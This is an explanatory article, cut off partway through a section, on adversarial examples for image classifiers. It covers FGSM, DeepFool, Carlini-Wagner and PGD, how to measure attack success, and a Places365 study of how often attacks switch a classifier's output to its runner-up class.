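# Adversarial examples that make a classifier output its runner-up class

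## How a classifier ranks classes, and what a small perturbation can change

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "laptop" or "tabby cat". Most are neural networks, which compute the class through a long chain of simple arithmetic. Training on labelled pictures sets the millions of constants in that arithmetic. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the classifier outputs a wrong class. People often cannot see the change.

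A classifier scores every class and outputs the one with the highest score, so each image also has a runner-up class. When a small perturbation changes the output, the runner-up seems the likely replacement. Some attacks rely on this, but how often it happens has to be measured.

### Scores, probabilities and the runner-up

For each picture the network computes one raw score per class, the logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. With z for the logits, p for the probabilities and k classes,

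p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_k))

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. Take a toy classifier with three classes and one picture:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.51 |
| B | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.31 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.19 |

The probabilities add up to 1.01 because of rounding. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the ranking is A, B, C by either logits or probabilities. The classifier outputs A. The runner-up class, which has the second-highest score on the unperturbed picture, is B.

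The margin of a class is its score minus the highest score among the other classes. In logits, A's margin is 2.0 − 1.5 = 0.5. A negative margin for the labelled class means that the classifier got the picture wrong. If the dataset's label for this picture were C, for example, that margin would be 1.0 − 2.0 = −1.0. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change any of the probabilities or margins, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

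Suppose someone alters the picture a little at a time. The logits change smoothly with the pixel values, so A must tie with another class before it can lose first place. The inputs where the top two classes tie make up the decision boundary. The classifier outputs A on one side of the boundary and the other class on the opposite side.

The logits in the table alone don't determine which wrong class is easier to reach. B's logit must gain 0.5 on A's, while C's must gain 1.0 and also overtake B's. But the attacker changes pixels, and some pixels may affect the gap between A and C far more strongly than any pixels affect the gap between A and B. In that case, C could overtake A with a smaller perturbation than B would need, so the distance to a decision boundary need not follow the order of the logits.

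"Runner-up" here always means the class ranked second on the unperturbed input. The definition has to specify the unperturbed input because, under any smooth change, the class about to win is in second place just before the output changes, whatever its original rank. If A was originally first and B second, and C passes B and then A, the classifier has not output the runner-up.

### How large a change is

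The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). They picked a label in advance and searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output it. AlexNet, an early image network, classified a varied set of pictures correctly but labelled them "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see.

The direction of a change matters much more than its size. In the same paper, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, reduced accuracy to zero on the networks under attack. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits almost unreadable, but accuracy stayed at 51%.

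Still, size needs a measure, since without a limit an attacker could just paste in a photograph of an ostrich. Two measures are common:

- The L2 norm squares the change in every pixel value, adds up the squares and takes the square root. It is ordinary straight-line distance.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change in any single value.

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make, measured by one of these norms. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the L-infinity budget as a limit on how much each pixel may change, with no limit on how many pixels change. They also acknowledge that no such norm perfectly measures what people perceive as similar.

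A typical budget is 4/255. Ordinary images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets each value rise or fall by at most 4. A red value of 120 could end up anywhere from 116 to 124. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models by their resistance to attack, uses this L-infinity budget for ImageNet, the dataset behind most of the experiments. Its limits come from earlier work, which set them low enough that the true label should stay the same.

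The two norms permit quite different changes, so a budget means little unless the norm is known. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values each, holds 150,528 numbers. If each number moves by 4/255, the L2 length of the change is about 6.1. An attack with an L2 budget of 6.1 could instead move 37 colour values from 0 to 255 and leave the rest unchanged.

Changing each pixel value by four steps out of 255 can matter because the effects add up across pixels, as Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. If a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, the weights have an average magnitude of w, and each value may move by at most ε, an attacker can move the score by ε × w × n by raising every value with a positive weight and lowering every value with a negative one. With the limit per pixel fixed, this total grows with the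 number of pixels.

In the toy classifier, A leads B by only 0.5. If the 150,528 values affect that lead with an average weight of 0.001 in magnitude, shifting each value by 4/255 can change the lead by about 2.4, enough to put B ahead. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because it mostly cancels out. Deep networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

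### What the attacker wants and what the attacker knows

Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, distinguish untargeted from targeted attacks. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any label other than the correct one. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs the attacker's chosen wrong class. If the toy picture shows an A and the chosen class is C, a change that makes the classifier output B succeeds as an untargeted attack but fails as a targeted one.

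When an untargeted attack makes the classifier output the runner-up, B, the result tells us something about the classifier (and partly about the attack), because the experimenter didn't choose B. If the experimenter did choose B as the target, the useful measurement is how often the attack succeeded or how small a change it needed. Carlini and Wagner regard an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate, version of running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original input. With a thousand classes, the full search takes a lot of computation, which is one reason to want a good guess about which class to target.

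Attacks also differ in their access to the model. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture. The attacker mainly wants that knowledge in order to compute the gradient, which lists how fast some quantity changes as each pixel value rises. That quantity is usually the loss, the number that training reduces, which is high when the correct class has a low probability.

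The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It works in a single step:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for the original, the unperturbed picture.
2. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
3. Move every pixel value by the full budget in the direction of its sign.

This one step, with a budget of 0.25, made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered handwritten digits. That budget is about sixteen times 4/255, but people can still read the digits, which are nearly pure black and white. Later attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient each time.

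An attacker without access to the model's gradient can query the model repeatedly and watch its outputs, or can build the example on a surrogate model whose gradients are available and then try it on the target. An example that also fools the target is said to transfer. Early on, Szegedy and colleagues found that examples built on one digit network made a smaller network misclassify 20.3% of the pictures, while random noise of somewhat greater size caused no errors.

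Transfer attacks are much less reliable than attacks with direct access, and their success varies greatly with the target. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) tested LGV, a strong transfer attack. Its success rate fell from 87.39% to 2.17% when they switched to a target model with a defence from 2020. Transfer also makes it harder to identify the runner-up, because the surrogate and target models may rank different classes second.

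### Error rate and attack success rate

Papers report the effect of an attack with two measures that are easy to confuse. The error rate is the share of all test images for which the model's output differs from the dataset's label. The attack success rate, as Dong and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, is the share of images the model gets wrong after the perturbation, out of those it got right before.

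One can get from the first to the second, at least as a lower bound. Let e be the error rate on clean images, meaning unperturbed ones, and E the error rate under attack. At most a share e of the images was wrong both before and after, so at least E − e went from right to wrong. The share that was right at the start is 1 − e. Hence

attack success rate ≥ (E − e) / (1 − e)

Suppose a classifier gets 25 of 100 images wrong before the attack (e = 25%) and 85 wrong after it (E = 85%). At least 60 of the 75 images it classified correctly must then have become misclassified, so the attack's success rate is at least 80%. The rate can be higher because a perturbation from a surrogate model sometimes pushes a misclassified image onto the right class by accident. If that happens to five of the 25, then 65 of the 75 must have become misclassified, a success rate of about 87%.

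The bound is exact if every image misclassified before the attack still counts as wrong afterward. This holds for robust accuracy, which Croce and colleagues define as the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Making no change is within the budget, so an image that the model misclassifies without an attack also counts as wrong under this measure.

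The gap between the two rates is larger for weaker attacks or more robust models. One model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) is 70.5% accurate on clean images and 40.0% accurate under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the usual budget of 4/255. Its error rate is therefore 60% under attack, but it is already 29.5% on clean images, so the formula gives a success rate of only about 43%. For this reason, the checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes reporting clean accuracy next to any result under attack.

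Models trained to resist attack usually have a significant error rate even on clean images. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that such models have 50–84% accuracy on clean images and 26–64% under AutoAttack at 4/255.

Papers define an attack's success differently. Djilani and colleagues, in *RobustBlack*, count any change of output, including a change from one wrong class to another. Suppose the toy picture's label is C, the classifier wrongly outputs A, and an attack changes the output to B. *RobustBlack* counts this as a success, while Dong and colleagues' formula excludes the image entirely. For targeted attacks, Dong and colleagues instead divide by all test images. Success rates from different papers may not be comparable, because their denominators can differ.

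### ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs from the web, and researchers nearly always mean the version with 1,000 classes. That version has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images, with one label per image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The organisers kept the test labels private, so in practice researchers test on the validation images.

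Many ImageNet classes are very similar, some of them by design. The dataset includes 120 breeds of dog because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions. Other classes are similar by accident. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) lists "sunglasses" and "sunglass", "laptop" and "notebook", and "missile" and "projectile, missile" as pairs of classes with essentially the same pictures. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues ran the model OpenCLIP on the training images labelled "laptop". It output "notebook" for 44.6% of them and "laptop" for 35.8%. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) examined pairs for which human annotators accept both labels, and none of the models it tested did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

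Many photographs also show several things at once. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation set and found that a third of the images should have more than one label, separately from the roughly 12% whose original label is wrong. For example, a picture of a sports car usually contains a car wheel, and "car wheel" is a separate class.

Switching the output to the runner-up class can count as a full success for the attack even when the new label describes the picture as well as the old one did. For example, if the top two classes are "laptop" and "notebook", their logits are probably close, and a very small perturbation may be enough to swap them.

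## DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack: finding a nearby boundary

The distance to a decision boundary depends on the gap between the two classes' logits and on how fast that gap closes as the pixel values change. In a linear classifier that rate is the same for every input, so the distance has an exact formula. DeepFool (2015) and the Carlini-Wagner attack (2016) search for a nearby boundary in a neural network, where the rate varies with the input. Many later attacks reuse parts of one or the other.

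### The distance to a boundary in a linear classifier

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

z_i = w_i · x + b_i

Here x is the list of pixel values, w_i is the list of weights for class i, and b_i is the constant. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

Suppose the classifier outputs A, and an attacker wants class i to draw level. The gap to close is z_A − z_i, and a perturbation r closes it by (w_i − w_A) · r. Among all perturbations of a given L2 length, the most effective one points in the same direction as w_i − w_A. It closes the gap by its own length times the length of w_i − w_A. The shortest perturbation that closes the whole gap therefore has length

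d_i = (z_A − z_i) / ‖w_i − w_A‖₂

where ‖ ‖₂ is the L2 norm. The perturbation itself is

r = (w_i − w_A) × (z_A − z_i) / ‖w_i − w_A‖₂²

Under the L-infinity norm, the attacker does best to move every pixel value by the same amount ε, following the sign of its entry in w_i − w_A. This closes the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries, written ‖w_i − w_A‖₁. The L-infinity distance is therefore

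d_i = (z_A − z_i) / ‖w_i − w_A‖₁

and the perturbation moves every value by exactly d_i.

The picture in the toy example has just two pixel values, both 0 at the start, and we ignore the usual limits on pixel values. Class A has the weights (0, 0), so its logit stays at 2.0 however the picture changes.

| Class | Logit at (0, 0) | Weights | Gap to A | Rate (norm of the weight difference) | Distance |
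|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |

B is the runner-up, but the boundary with C is half as far away. Changing the picture to (0, 0.5) raises C's logit to 2.0, level with A's, and leaves B's at 1.5. To bring B's logit level with A's, the attacker has to change the picture to (1, 0). C's boundary is closer because C's gap to A, though twice as large as B's, closes four times as fast.

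If the rates were the same for all classes, classes with higher logits would be nearer, so the runner-up would always be nearest. Anyone who guesses that the runner-up is nearest is in effect assuming that the rates don't differ enough to outweigh the differences between the gaps.

The nearest class can also depend on the norm. In the table, both norms give the same distances because each weight difference has only one nonzero entry. A fourth class, D, with a logit of 0.8 and weights (1.5, 1.5), would have a gap of 1.2 to A. Its L2 distance would be 1.2 / 2.12, or about 0.57, so C would still be nearest at 0.5. But its L-infinity distance would be 1.2 / 3 = 0.4, so D would be nearest under that norm even though it has the lowest logit.

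### DeepFool

A neural network isn't linear, but over a short enough distance it behaves almost as if it were. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the distance formula to a linear approximation of the network, take the step it suggests, and then make a new approximation. For a picture that the network classifies as A, the procedure is:

1. Compute every class's score and its gradient at the current picture. For each other class i, the gradient of its score minus the gradient of A's score takes the place of w_i − w_A.
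2. Estimate the distance to each class's boundary with the formula.
3. Step to the nearest of these estimated boundaries.
4. If the network still outputs A, return to step 1 with the new picture.
5. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, because the steps often end exactly on the boundary instead of beyond it.

DeepFool chooses the nearest class again in every round, whereas some later attacks choose a class once, before the first step. The class DeepFool reaches is often the runner-up, as *On the reversibility of adversarial attacks* (2022) found for 65.79% of its examples on one network.

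With only two classes, the procedure is a form of Newton's method, which finds where a curve reaches zero by following its tangent. Suppose A's lead after a move of length t is e^(−t) − 0.5, which reaches zero at t = 0.69315. The first step goes to 0.5, the second to 0.676 and the third to 0.69299, just short of the boundary. The extra 2% then moves the picture across.

DeepFool does worse when the lead falls faster and faster. Take a lead of 2 − t − t², which reaches zero at t = 1. Its slope at t = 0 is −1, so DeepFool's first step has length 2 and crosses the boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the output changes, so it returns a perturbation twice as long as necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that their method is greedy and doesn't guarantee the smallest perturbation.

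Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, checked the linear estimate by computing points on the boundary of a small network that separates ships from planes. The estimated distance was too small by a factor of about 2 for pictures very close to the boundary, and sometimes by a factor of 20 or more for pictures farther away. The estimated direction was much more accurate. When they searched along it until the output changed, they usually found a boundary only slightly farther away than the nearest one they knew of, 1.06 times as far on average. For 7% of the pictures, however, the search left the range of valid images first. These results support DeepFool's use of repeated steps, though a network with two classes can't be used to test whether the linear estimate picks the right class.

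With a thousand classes, step 1 takes a lot of computation because each class needs its own gradient. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used collection of attacks, lists the number of classes to test against as one of DeepFool's settings. If an implementation tests only the classes with the highest scores, it will miss any nearer boundary with a low-ranked class, which biases its results towards the runner-up. The library has no targeted version of DeepFool.

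Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested DeepFool on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet. They divided the L2 norm of each perturbation by the L2 norm of the image and averaged the results. They compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method and the original search of Szegedy and colleagues.

| Network and dataset | DeepFool | Fast gradient sign | Szegedy and colleagues |
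|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 20% | 100% | 25% |
| Fully connected network, MNIST | 11% | 39% | 12% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | 12% | 2.4% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.0% | 13% | 3.9% |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.27% | 3.5% | not run |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.19% | 4.7% | not run |

DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On the CIFAR-10 LeNet, it took 220 milliseconds per image, compared with 50 milliseconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than 7 seconds for the older search.

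The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fast gradient sign method, which limits the L-infinity norm, while the table reports the L2 norm. The method also had to use one budget for all pictures, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, while DeepFool adapts the perturbation size to each picture. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the L-infinity version of DeepFool and measured perturbations in that norm, the fast gradient sign method's were about two to three times as large as DeepFool's on MNIST and CIFAR-10, instead of roughly four to five times.

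The DeepFool paper also describes training the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks further on the perturbed pictures. After five passes over DeepFool's pictures, the average perturbation needed to fool the MNIST networks had risen by about 50%. Training on the larger perturbations of the fast gradient sign method could make a network easier to fool. The paper attributes this to the fact that such large perturbations can change what the picture shows. Magnifying one DeepFool perturbation, for example, made a "1" start to look like a "7".

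### The Carlini-Wagner attack

DeepFool stops at the first boundary it crosses. Carlini and Wagner instead keep searching for a shorter perturbation, and they let the attacker choose the class. Gradient methods can't easily handle the condition "the network outputs class t", so they replace it with a number that is zero or less exactly when t has at least the highest score. They tried seven such formulas. The one they settled on is

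f(x') = max( (highest logit among the other classes) − z_t, −κ )

where x' is the perturbed picture and κ (kappa) is a constant of zero or more. The first part is the margin of the chosen class t with its sign reversed. In the toy example, with C as the chosen class, f starts at 2.0 − 1.0 = 1.0. The attack then minimises

(L2 length of the perturbation)² + c × f(x')

over all valid pictures. The constant c sets the trade-off between a short perturbation and a wrong output. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbations were longer than they had to be. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, in 20 rounds of trial and error. Each round can take up to 10,000 gradient steps.

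The constant κ sets how far class t must lead the next class before f stops decreasing. A tie is enough when κ = 0, while κ = 20 requires a lead of 20 logits, which would make class t about 485 million times as probable as the next class. Examples made with a larger κ transfer better to other networks. Carlini and Wagner trained two digit networks on separate halves of MNIST and tested the examples made for one network on the other. The share that transferred rose steadily with κ, reaching nearly 100% at κ = 20.

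The choice of target class greatly affects the length of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner report results for the easiest wrong class for each picture, a randomly chosen one, and the hardest. The table gives the average L2 lengths, with pixel values from 0 to 1, alongside the results of their own implementation of DeepFool.

| Dataset | Easiest class | Random class | Hardest class | DeepFool |
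|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 2.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 0.91 |

On ImageNet, the hardest class took a perturbation about seven times as long as the easiest, compared with about twice as long on MNIST. With more classes, a poor choice of target lengthens the perturbation more. Even the easiest class in the ImageNet row may not be the nearest, because Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly drawn classes per picture to save time. A draw of 100 from the 999 wrong classes includes the runner-up only about one time in ten.

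The same paper has an L-infinity version of the attack. Penalising only the largest change works badly because the gradient then acts only on that pixel, even when others have changed almost as much. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all the changes are below it. On ImageNet, the average perturbation for the easiest class was 0.004, about one of the 255 steps in a pixel's range.

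### The untargeted form and cross-entropy attacks

The untargeted form of the loss drops the chosen class. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, write it, for a picture with label y, as

max( z_y − (highest logit among the other classes) + κ, 0 )

Apart from the cut-off, this is the margin of the labelled class. Only two logits affect its gradient at any moment. The attack lowers the label's logit and raises the highest logit among the wrong classes. At the start, the wrong class with the highest logit is by definition the runner-up.

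In the toy example, this leads the attack to the farther boundary. The first step raises B's logit, so the picture moves from (0, 0) towards (1, 0). C's logit stays at 1.0 along this path, so C never overtakes B, and the attack crosses into B at a distance of 1.0. DeepFool would have compared the distances to the boundaries and crossed into C at a distance of 0.5.

But an attack that starts by raising the runner-up can end in a different class. If C's weights were (2, 0) instead of (0, 2), the same first step would raise C faster than B. C would overtake B a third of the way along, the attack would switch to raising C, and C would draw level with A at a distance of 0.5. Carlini and Wagner also restart their search from random points near the original, and at some of these points another class may already be ahead of the runner-up.

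Many other attacks try to increase cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the label's probability. Its gradient is

sum over all wrong classes i of p_i × (gradient of z_i − gradient of z_y)

Every wrong class contributes to the cross-entropy gradient in proportion to its probability. In the toy example, B contributes 0.31 × (0.5, 0) and C contributes 0.19 × (0, 2), for a total of about (0.15, 0.37). C contributes more despite its lower probability because its logit rises four times as fast. But a faster-rising logit can offset only a limited gap in probability. If the runner-up leads the third class by 5 logits, it is 148 times as probable, and the cross-entropy gradient points toward the runner-up almost as directly as the margin loss gradient does.

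The best-known cross-entropy attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) start it from a random point within the budget. Each iteration takes a fast gradient sign step of a small fixed size, then moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. On CIFAR-10 they used a budget of 8 out of 255, with 7 or 20 steps of size 2.

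PGD maximizes the loss within the budget rather than finding the nearest boundary. Starting from (0, 0) in the toy example, it raises both pixel values equally and reaches C's boundary at (0.5, 0.5). With a budget of 1.0, it continues to (1, 1), where C leads by a full logit. In Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network, a loss-based attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 ended 0.494 away from the original, although the nearest boundary was only 0.178 away.

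Zhang and colleagues point out that cross-entropy is also almost flat where the network is confident in the label. All the p_i are then close to zero, and so is the gradient. This made it a poor fit for Carlini and Wagner's method, which needs one value of c for the entire search. In their tests, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss was around one millionth near the original but one half near the adversarial example, so a c large enough to start the search was far too large later. With a randomly chosen target class on MNIST, cross-entropy led to perturbations about 25% longer than the margin loss on logits did.

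Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a network so that its logits become very large. Their absolute values add up to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 in an ordinary network. This makes the gradient of the probabilities so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and DeepFool makes no progress. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the logits directly, and their attack still succeeded on every picture.

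Small gradients affect PGD less, because it uses only their signs. Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attack. The choice of loss hardly mattered for this network, whose accuracy was 46.8% with that loss and 45.8% with cross-entropy. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same picture, the final losses were nearly equal, but the final pictures were far apart. Even with nearly equal losses, the runs may not all have ended in the same wrong class.

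### How near the attacks get

In Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 results, DeepFool's perturbations are longer on average (0.85) than those their own attack needed for the hardest target class (0.51). So DeepFool can return a perturbation much longer than necessary. Part of the difference in length may come from how they implemented DeepFool, and their attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 attacks.

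*AttackBench* (2024) scores many attack implementations by how close each comes to the smallest perturbations that any of the tested attacks found. DeepFool scored between 48% and 67%, depending on the implementation and the test, while the leading attacks scored 96–99%. The original DeepFool code ran only three or four forward passes, compared with several hundred to a thousand for the leading attacks.

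Even the best of several attacks can miss a nearby boundary. A network built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, is exactly linear within each of a huge number of small regions. In *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) used this property to compute the smallest perturbation within a region that reaches each wrong class, with a version of the distance formula that keeps the picture in that region. There are too many regions to check them all, so their attack searches several hundred near the best adversarial example found so far.

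On an ordinary MNIST network, this made little difference. With an L2 budget of 1.5, accuracy was 19.8% under DeepFool, 8.8% under the Carlini-Wagner attack and 7.8% under the new attack. The difference was much larger on a network trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With an L2 budget of 2.0, its accuracy was 91.8% under DeepFool, about 65% under Carlini-Wagner, 53.6% under PGD with 10,000 restarts, and 3.2% under the new attack. Most of these pictures had a boundary within the budget that the established attacks didn't find. On such a network, the class that DeepFool ends up in may depend more on how DeepFool searches than on which class is nearest.

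### Why rounding can undo an attack

All these attacks treat pixel values as continuous, so the values must be converted to whole numbers when an adversarial example is saved as an ordinary image file. *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes three common ways to do this: rounding to the nearest whole number, cutting off the decimals, and rounding up. A value raised from 120 to 120.24 becomes 120 with either of the first two methods and 121 with the third.

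Rounding pixel values to the nearest whole number can remove most of a very small perturbation. DeepFool's average perturbation for GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the picture's L2 norm. In a uniformly mid-grey picture, an evenly spread change of that size would move each value by about a quarter of a unit, and rounding would restore the original exactly. Real perturbations are uneven, so some changes survive while others vanish or grow to a full unit.

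The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 tends to produce examples that barely cross the boundary, so the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one. Once the two scores are equal, the misclassification term of the loss is zero and the attack only minimizes the length of the perturbation, which moves the image back towards the original. Zhang and colleagues describe how the search then oscillates across the boundary. Rounding can move the result back to the correct side, as *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) also notes.

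Zhang and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with a single value of c, and rounding lowered its success rate from 97% to 87%. When they tried five values of c for each picture, the rate fell only from 100% to 99%. Their own attack rounds after every step, so that later steps can correct the rounding error. On ImageNet, rounding after every step instead of once at the end cut the average length of the final perturbation from 1.43 to 0.32.

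Carlini and Wagner round first and then, if the attack has stopped working, change one pixel value at a time until it works again. They report that this repair never failed, and their published success rates are for valid, rounded images. Zhu and colleagues use the gradient to decide which way to round each value, so that 120.24 becomes 121 if a higher value helps the attack and 120 if it doesn't. An attacker can also set κ above zero, which makes the perturbation longer but gives the wrong class a lead that can be large enough to survive rounding. PGD usually produces such a lead already, because it keeps going after crossing the boundary.

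## Places365: how often the new class is the old runner-up

*On the reversibility of adversarial attacks*, by Chau Yi Li and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London, reports how often attacks on photographs of scenes change the classifier's output to the runner-up class. The researchers ranked all the classes for each original photograph, attacked the photograph, and looked up where the new class had ranked. They mainly wanted to know whether someone who sees only the new class can work out the old one.

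### The networks and the attacks

Places365 is a dataset of photographs in 365 scene classes, such as "castle" and "classroom". Li and colleagues randomly split its validation images into two halves of 18,250, each with 50 images per class. They used one half to record which original classes turn into which new ones, and the other to test guesses based on that record. The networks were AlexNet and two versions of a later design, the 18-layer ResNet-18 and the 50-layer ResNet-50.

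Scenes are hard to tell apart, and these networks make many errors without any attack. ResNet-50 is right on 54.25% of the clean images, and the labelled class is among its five highest for 84.98%. AlexNet is right on 46.76%. All four attacks therefore start from the class the network outputs, right or wrong, and try to change it:

- DeepFool steps to the nearest estimated boundary until the output changes.
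- Untargeted FGSM, the fast gradient sign method, lowers the probability of the current output.
- Random-target FGSM aims for a class drawn from the other 364.
- Least-likely FGSM aims for the class ranked last.

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) proposed the last of these as a way to get more interesting mistakes, such as a dog classified as an airplane.

### Where a single gradient step leads

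In its original form, FGSM takes a single step. With x for the original, y for the class the network outputs and ε for the budget, the untargeted version is

x' = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss for y)

The targeted version uses the loss for the chosen class instead and subtracts the step, which makes that class more probable.

The untargeted formula doesn't specify a new class, but the cross-entropy gradient gives more weight to wrong classes that are already probable. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, Hou, Han and Li (2022) conclude that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted at similar classes. When they attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, the many-step relative of FGSM, it labelled almost half of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. A network they trained with extra weight on such similar pairs labelled 30.6% of the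 dogs as cats.

A single step can also overshoot the runner-up. The toy classifier has logits of 2.0 for A, 1.5 for B and 1.0 for C. Suppose a step of size ε raises B's logit by ε and C's by 1.5ε, and leaves A's unchanged. With ε = 0.6, the runner-up B wins with 2.1, ahead of A with 2.0 and C with 1.9. With ε = 1.2, C wins with 2.8, ahead of B with 2.7. An attack that took small steps and stopped at the first change of output would have ended in B.

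Single steps tend to be long. In *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026) measured an average L2 length of 1.184 for FGSM's perturbations on an ImageNet network, about eight times DeepFool's 0.145. The many-step version of FGSM averaged 0.235.

Li and colleagues give neither the budget nor the number of steps, so the Places365 experiment may have used more than one step. An earlier paper from the same group, *Exploiting vulnerabilities of deep neural networks for privacy protection* (Sanchez-Matilla, Li and colleagues, 2020), used the name FGSM for an iterative attack with 20 steps of 1/255 and a budget of 16/255. If the Places365 experiment did the same, overshooting had less effect on its results.

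### The ranks

The table shows how often the new class held each rank on the original, for the two untargeted attacks.

| Attack | Network | 2nd (runner-up) | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 2nd–5th, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted FGSM | AlexNet | 29.90% | 13.82% | 8.54% | 5.98% | 58.24% |
| Untargeted FGSM | ResNet-18 | 37.85% | 16.68% | 9.35% | 6.50% | 70.38% |
| Untargeted FGSM | ResNet-50 | 41.10% | 17.02% | 9.61% | 6.14% | 73.87% |
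| DeepFool | AlexNet | 73.40% | 13.83% | 4.68% | 2.77% | 97.14% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-18 | 67.11% | 17.11% | 5.26% | 5.26% | 94.74% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-50 | 65.79% | 18.42% | 5.26% | 2.63% | 92.10% |

A new class drawn at random from the other 364 would be the runner-up 0.27% of the time. The lowest figure in the runner-up column is about 109 times that. Untargeted FGSM still usually led to a class other than the runner-up, and for 26–42% of its examples the new class was not in the classifier's original top five.

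DeepFool changes the output to the runner-up more often than FGSM because it stops at a nearby decision boundary, which is often the boundary with the runner-up. FGSM steps in a direction that combines the influence of all the wrong classes. With hundreds of scene classes and an uncertain network, the runner-up may contribute only a small part of that direction.

The DeepFool rows call for caution, partly because the four AlexNet ranks add up to 94.68%, not the printed 97.14%. Every other row adds up correctly. Another reason is that the ResNet-50 row probably describes a sample of 38 pictures, or a small multiple of that, instead of thousands. Its percentages equal 25, 7, 2 and 1 out of 38, and a percentage with two decimals matches a multiple of 1/38 by chance only about once in 260 times. The ResNet-18 figures likewise fit a sample of 76, and the AlexNet figures a sample of 470. Li and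 colleagues don't mention a smaller sample, so these sizes are inferred only from the arithmetic.

If the ResNet-50 figure is based on 38 pictures, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 79%. The lower end is above FGSM's 41.10%, so the gap between the attacks is probably real. The decline in DeepFool's figures from AlexNet to ResNet-50 could easily be due to chance.

### Why ResNet-50 was still right on 42.5% of DeepFool's examples

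DeepFool seems to have barely worked by another measure, ResNet-50's accuracy. The model output the labelled class for 54.25% of the clean images, 42.54% of the DeepFool examples and 16.72% of the untargeted FGSM examples.

Part of the explanation is that an attack can correct a network's mistake. If the network classifies a castle as a palace, with "castle" as the runner-up, DeepFool is likely to change the output to "castle", which is the correct class.

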